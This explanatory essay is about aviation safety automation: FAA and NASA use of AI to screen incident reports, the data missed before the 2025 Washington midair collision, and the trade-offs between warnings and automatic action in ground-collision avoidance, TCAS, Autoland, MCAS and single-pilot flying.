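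Reporting to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary and confidential, and pilots who report an accidental violation within ten days generally avoid a penalty. The *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles the reports. Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics screen each report within five working days. They put it in a broad category, combine it with others about the same event and decide whether it needs detailed analysis. If it does, an analyst may phone the reporter for more information before coding the event and adding it to a public database. When a report describes a hazard, such as a confusing taxiway marking, NASA alerts an organisation that can correct it but cannot order the correction itself.

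The system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. If each screening took five minutes, having two analysts read each of 10,000 reports would take almost 1,700 hours a month, the work of about ten full-time people, which is enough to make automation attractive.

Auditing an automated screener would be difficult, however, because NASA destroys the original reports after processing to protect the people who filed them. It keeps the broad category of every report, but the category doesn't show whether a dismissed report was serious. According to an old InvestigateWest article, 20 percent of reports received full processing. If the share is still similar, auditors would have little to re-read for most reports, so NASA would have to audit dismissed reports before destroying them.

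*Uncovering Resilient Behavior in the Aviation Safety Reporting System*, for example, applies language models to these reports to look for ways that crews recover from trouble. A mistake in such a study might distort a finding about crews, but it wouldn't stop an analyst from seeing a report.

### What the data contained before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, sets out what the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found in the safety data. Several sources contained evidence of the danger:

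| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes | February 2020 to October 2024 |
| Cockpit collision warnings picked up on the ground | About 15 a month | April 2023 to March 2025 |
| ARIA, an automatic risk detector | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 |
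| Radar tracks on two helicopter routes | 348 encounters within 500 feet | January 2018 to February 2025 |

KBIA (2025) reports 15,214 close encounters in 944,179 commercial operations between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. (These are not the 85 pilot reports.) The airport had about two of these very close encounters a month, but that is only about one in 11,000 operations, so an individual pilot might never experience one.

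The FAA's automatic detector generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. They mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. An encounter could be dangerous without breaking one, because controllers often let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding airliners. According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the FAA largely reviewed events one at a time, and an investigator told the board that "the pattern was missed". Newsday reports that the FAA's acting head told senators the agency had investigated every close call.

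A reviewer could reasonably judge each encounter minor, even though hundreds of encounters in the same place showed that the route was unsafe. Screening reports more accurately by the FAA's existing standard would not have solved this problem. A model trained on the reviewers' 874 decisions would have learned to dismiss every report. Counting encounters by location would have been more useful, and it doesn't require AI.

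The data were also scattered. The FAA had not used the radar tracks to count close encounters, and the Army neither took part in the main data-sharing programme nor asked for the FAA's data. The jet's operator could not see the radar or ARIA data. Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

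After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. They later suggested marking "hotspots" on the pilots' chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground. The NTSB's probable cause included the placement of the route, the failure to review it and the available data, and the failure to act on recommendations.

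In the FAA's defence, it had no standard measure of when aircraft were too close, which made it hard to compare Washington with other busy airports. But the controllers had identified the location years before the accident. Better software could have strengthened their case, but someone with authority over the route would still have had to accept it.

### How the FAA has used AI since

The FAA was already testing language models before the collision. A paper it presented in 2024 describes prototypes that extract safety events from written reports. But the agency had not yet made this technology part of a process that would have led someone to move the route.

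In February 2025 the FAA began using AI to look for other places with heavy helicopter and airplane traffic, partly because of the volume of data. The agency's acting head said it receives "tens of millions of pieces" of safety data, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout* (2025) describes machine learning and language models that scan incident reports and other data for areas of risk.

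The first airport the FAA examined closely was Harry Reid International in Las Vegas. Agreements required helicopter operators to avoid arrival and departure corridors whose boundaries nobody had defined, and controllers were not warning returning tour helicopters and airplanes about each other. After controllers began directing the helicopters and issuing more warnings, close encounters fell by 30 percent in three weeks. The changes probably helped, but encounters might also have fallen by chance after an unusually bad period. Three weeks is a short time, and the FAA gave no figures for a comparable airport.

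Near Los Angeles, the FAA lowered the traffic pattern at Van Nuys Airport by 200 feet to separate it from aircraft landing at Burbank. Preliminary data showed fewer collision warnings for the Burbank arrivals, and the agency made the change permanent in January 2026.

The agency is also spending nearly $4 million to analyse runway incidents with Palantir's Foundry software, according to The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026). The analysis reportedly led the FAA to ban side-by-side landings at San Francisco. But the software looks for recurring patterns and could not have predicted the March 2026 collision between an airliner and a fire truck at New York's LaGuardia Airport, which had several causes.

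FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) describes two newer systems, one for its own staff and one shared with industry. Both combine data from different sources and flag unusual patterns for safety experts to study, so they support the experts rather than replace them. This approach suits the failure at Washington, where reviewers needed to see many events together. None of these accounts includes the number of known hazards the software misses. The FAA could measure this by giving the software only the data from before the Washington collision and a few other accidents, then checking whether it ranks those locations near the top.

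### When a warning comes too late

A person can prevent an accident only if there is enough time to notice the danger, decide what to do and act. In the Washington tower, an automatic conflict alert sounded about 26 seconds before the collision. The controller was talking to another helicopter and responded about six seconds later, first asking whether the Army crew could see the jet and then telling them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch during that instruction, which blocked the words "pass behind that".

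Six seconds was quick. Homendy cites a study in which expert controllers' average detection times for abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds.

An earlier alert gives people more time but causes more false alarms, because aircraft that seem likely to collide may still turn away. Homendy cites an estimate that 81 to 87 percent of controllers' conflict alerts are a nuisance. In the half hour before the collision, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions, and it sounded the same whether a conflict was mild or severe.

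A machine that acts by itself doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait until an accident is almost certain. This reduces false alarms. In a fast emergency, a system that acts in a person's place can therefore be more accurate than one that warns them, even if both use the same sensors.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force began using such a system on its F-16 fighters in 2014 and later added it to the F-35. Fighter pilots can fly into the ground because they are concentrating on a target, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn, in which case a warning is little use.

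The system repeats the same calculation many times a second:

1. It takes the jet's position, speed and direction from the navigation equipment and finds the ground ahead on a stored terrain map.
2. It predicts the path the jet would follow if an automatic recovery began immediately.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety margin.
4. If the path would soon cut into the margin, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the normal force of gravity.
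5. Once the jet is clear of the ground, it returns control to the pilot.

A jet diving at 30 degrees and 500 knots loses about 130 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up needs about 220 metres to stop the descent, not counting the height lost while the jet rolls level and builds up the pull. A warning that gave the pilot five seconds to react would have to sound about 870 metres above the ground, while a machine could start the pull-up much lower.

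The system waits to intervene because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. Intervening early would spoil attacks and training runs, and pilots would switch the system off. Its designers therefore put avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. Flight tests suggested that pilots found an intervention annoying if they still had more than about 1.5 seconds to recover by themselves.

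The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten F-16 pilots. In 2016, for example, a student over Arizona passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The instructor radioed the student to recover as the jet dived, and the system pulled the jet out. These saves are convincing evidence because flight recordings show where each jet was heading and whether its pilot was responding.

Figures for false activations are much scarcer than figures for saves, so the ratio between them isn't publicly known. A false activation normally causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing, which the pilot can override. It could be more dangerous in close formation or in combat. The system can also miss a real danger if the terrain map is wrong or the pilot has switched it off.

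### Überlingen and the duty to obey an advisory

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The instruction, called a resolution advisory, usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, and the pilots carry it out. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

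On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were flying towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two positions alone, during maintenance that had degraded the conflict alert and disabled the main telephone lines. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

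Either the automated advisory or the controller's instruction might have prevented the accident if everyone had followed the same source. The advisory became dangerous because one crew followed it and the other did not. If a pilot weighs the advisory against the controller's instruction as an extra check, the other crew cannot know what that pilot will decide.

International rules at the time were still unclear about which instruction took priority, even though two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in January 2001 after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, required pilots to follow a TCAS advisory even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path.

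Under this rule, the pilots still move the controls, but the machine in effect makes the decision. Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot that can fly the advisory itself, which removes the delay while the crew reacts. The crew can still disconnect it.

Designers also limited TCAS to avoid false or harmful instructions. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) quotes James Kuchar, who works on air traffic control there, describing the system as safe but prone to false alarms when planes fly close together. TCAS gives no resolution advisories near the ground, where a mistaken descent could be fatal, so the jet's crew received none before the Washington collision, which happened at 278 feet.

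NTSB simulations suggest this limit may be too cautious. The risk of a near collision in the same circumstances fell by more than 90 percent with a newer system, ACAS X, modified to give advisories down to 300 feet. The simulations covered one accident, so they don't show how many unnecessary advisories the change would cause at busy airports. The NTSB sensibly asked the FAA to study lower limits before requiring them.

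### An emergency landing without a pilot's help

Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, can land certain small aircraft when the pilot cannot. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself if it detects that the pilot may be incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, and announces the emergency by radio so controllers can clear other traffic. It then flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

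This may take many minutes, much longer than pulling out of a dive, but the extra time is little help to a passenger who cannot fly. It matters more whether a capable person has time to act, and sometimes no one aboard is capable.

Autoland was first reported used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system took over and landed the plane at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. It automatically broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, but according to the operator, both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks, and they chose to leave the system on because of the weather, the mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure.

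The landing shows that the system can work outside tests, although we can infer little about its failure rate from one success. The activation was also partly a false alarm, since the pilots could still fly. It did little harm because they could have taken back control, and a wrong activation would normally cause only an unnecessary landing and some disruption at the airport.

### MCAS and the cost of a false activation

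The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also acted without pilot input. The aircraft's larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was very high relative to the airflow. In that rare condition, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle of the airflow. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta wrongly showed that the nose was too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after a similar false activation in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

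Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and respond within about four seconds. At about 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS could move the tail about 1.1 degrees in that time. A full activation moved it 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. If the pilots corrected the movement but left MCAS running, it could activate again five seconds later. In the accidents, the same faulty sensor also set off other warnings, which made the problem harder to recognise. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

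False activations mattered more because the condition was rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot needs MCAS once in ten million flights and that its sensor wrongly signals the condition once in a million. Ten of every 11 activations would then be false. Designers of a system for a very rare emergency should therefore judge it largely by what happens when it activates by mistake. Requiring two independent sensors to agree, as automatic reactor shutdown does, would make false activations far rarer. Boeing's later correction compares both sensors, limits MCAS to one activation per event and ensures that pilots can overpower it.

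Incident review might also have prevented the first crash. The day before, another crew experienced the same fault on the same aircraft and stopped the movement by switching off the electric trim. They reported faulty speed and altitude readings, but did not mention the switch they had used or the stall warning that had shaken the control column throughout the flight. Without those details, maintenance staff treated the problem as less serious than it was.

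### What allowed these systems to act alone

The case for letting the successful systems act alone is much like the case for automatic reactor shutdown. A capable person had too little time to act or was not available, the task was narrow enough to test repeatedly, and a false activation did little harm compared with the accident it was meant to prevent.

| System | Time for a person to act | Task | Likely result of a false activation |
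|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance | A second or two | Clear the terrain | A short climb |
| TCAS advisory, flown by pilot or autopilot | 15 to 35 seconds | Climb or descend | A small change of height |
| Autoland | Possibly many minutes, but perhaps no pilot able to use them | Land at a suitable airport | An unnecessary landing |
| MCAS as first designed | Seconds | Push the nose down | Repeated dives that pilots had to stop |

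MCAS had a narrow task, but its false activations were harmless only if pilots reacted as quickly as Boeing assumed. A safeguard that depends on a fast human response needs testing with ordinary pilots who don't expect the fault and are dealing with other alarms.

A lack of time also isn't enough to justify automation. If a machine often chooses the wrong action, acting faster only causes harm sooner. When there is time, as with most incident reports, an organisation loses little by asking a person to check.

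### Flying with one pilot at the controls

Some manufacturers and airlines want to reduce the crew on long flights. Under one proposal, extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would stay at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on this and on flying with a single pilot throughout. The research, led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations in current cockpits were as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included incapacitation, fatigue, grogginess after waking, and the loss of a colleague who notices mistakes.

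A calculation that aviation doctors have long used shows why a rare event such as incapacitation matters. A pilot with a 1 percent chance of sudden incapacitation in a year has about a one in a million chance in any hour. If incapacitation could cause an immediate accident during only a tenth of flying time, the hourly risk of an accident is one in ten million. If the second pilot fails to take over in one such case in 100, that risk falls to one in a billion.

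If nobody else can fly, incapacitation at any point in the flight could be fatal, so the risk rises 1,000-fold, to about one in a million an hour. A resting colleague would remove much of that increase, but someone or something has to notice the problem and wake the colleague, who then has to understand a situation they haven't been following.

An automatic landing system could also fill the gap, but to restore the original figure it would have to fail in no more than one incapacitation in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. Many of the tests could be run in simulators, but they would have to include bad weather and equipment faults as well as otherwise normal flights.

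For an automated system, recognising that a pilot is incapacitated may be harder than landing the aircraft. The system can detect that a pilot has stopped responding, but a pilot confused by illness or lack of oxygen may keep pressing buttons and giving plausible answers. A system that is slow to take over may let the confused pilot crash, while one that takes over too readily may take control from a healthy pilot who is handling a fault it can't detect. A second pilot can ask a question and judge the answer, and also catches mistakes unrelated to illness.
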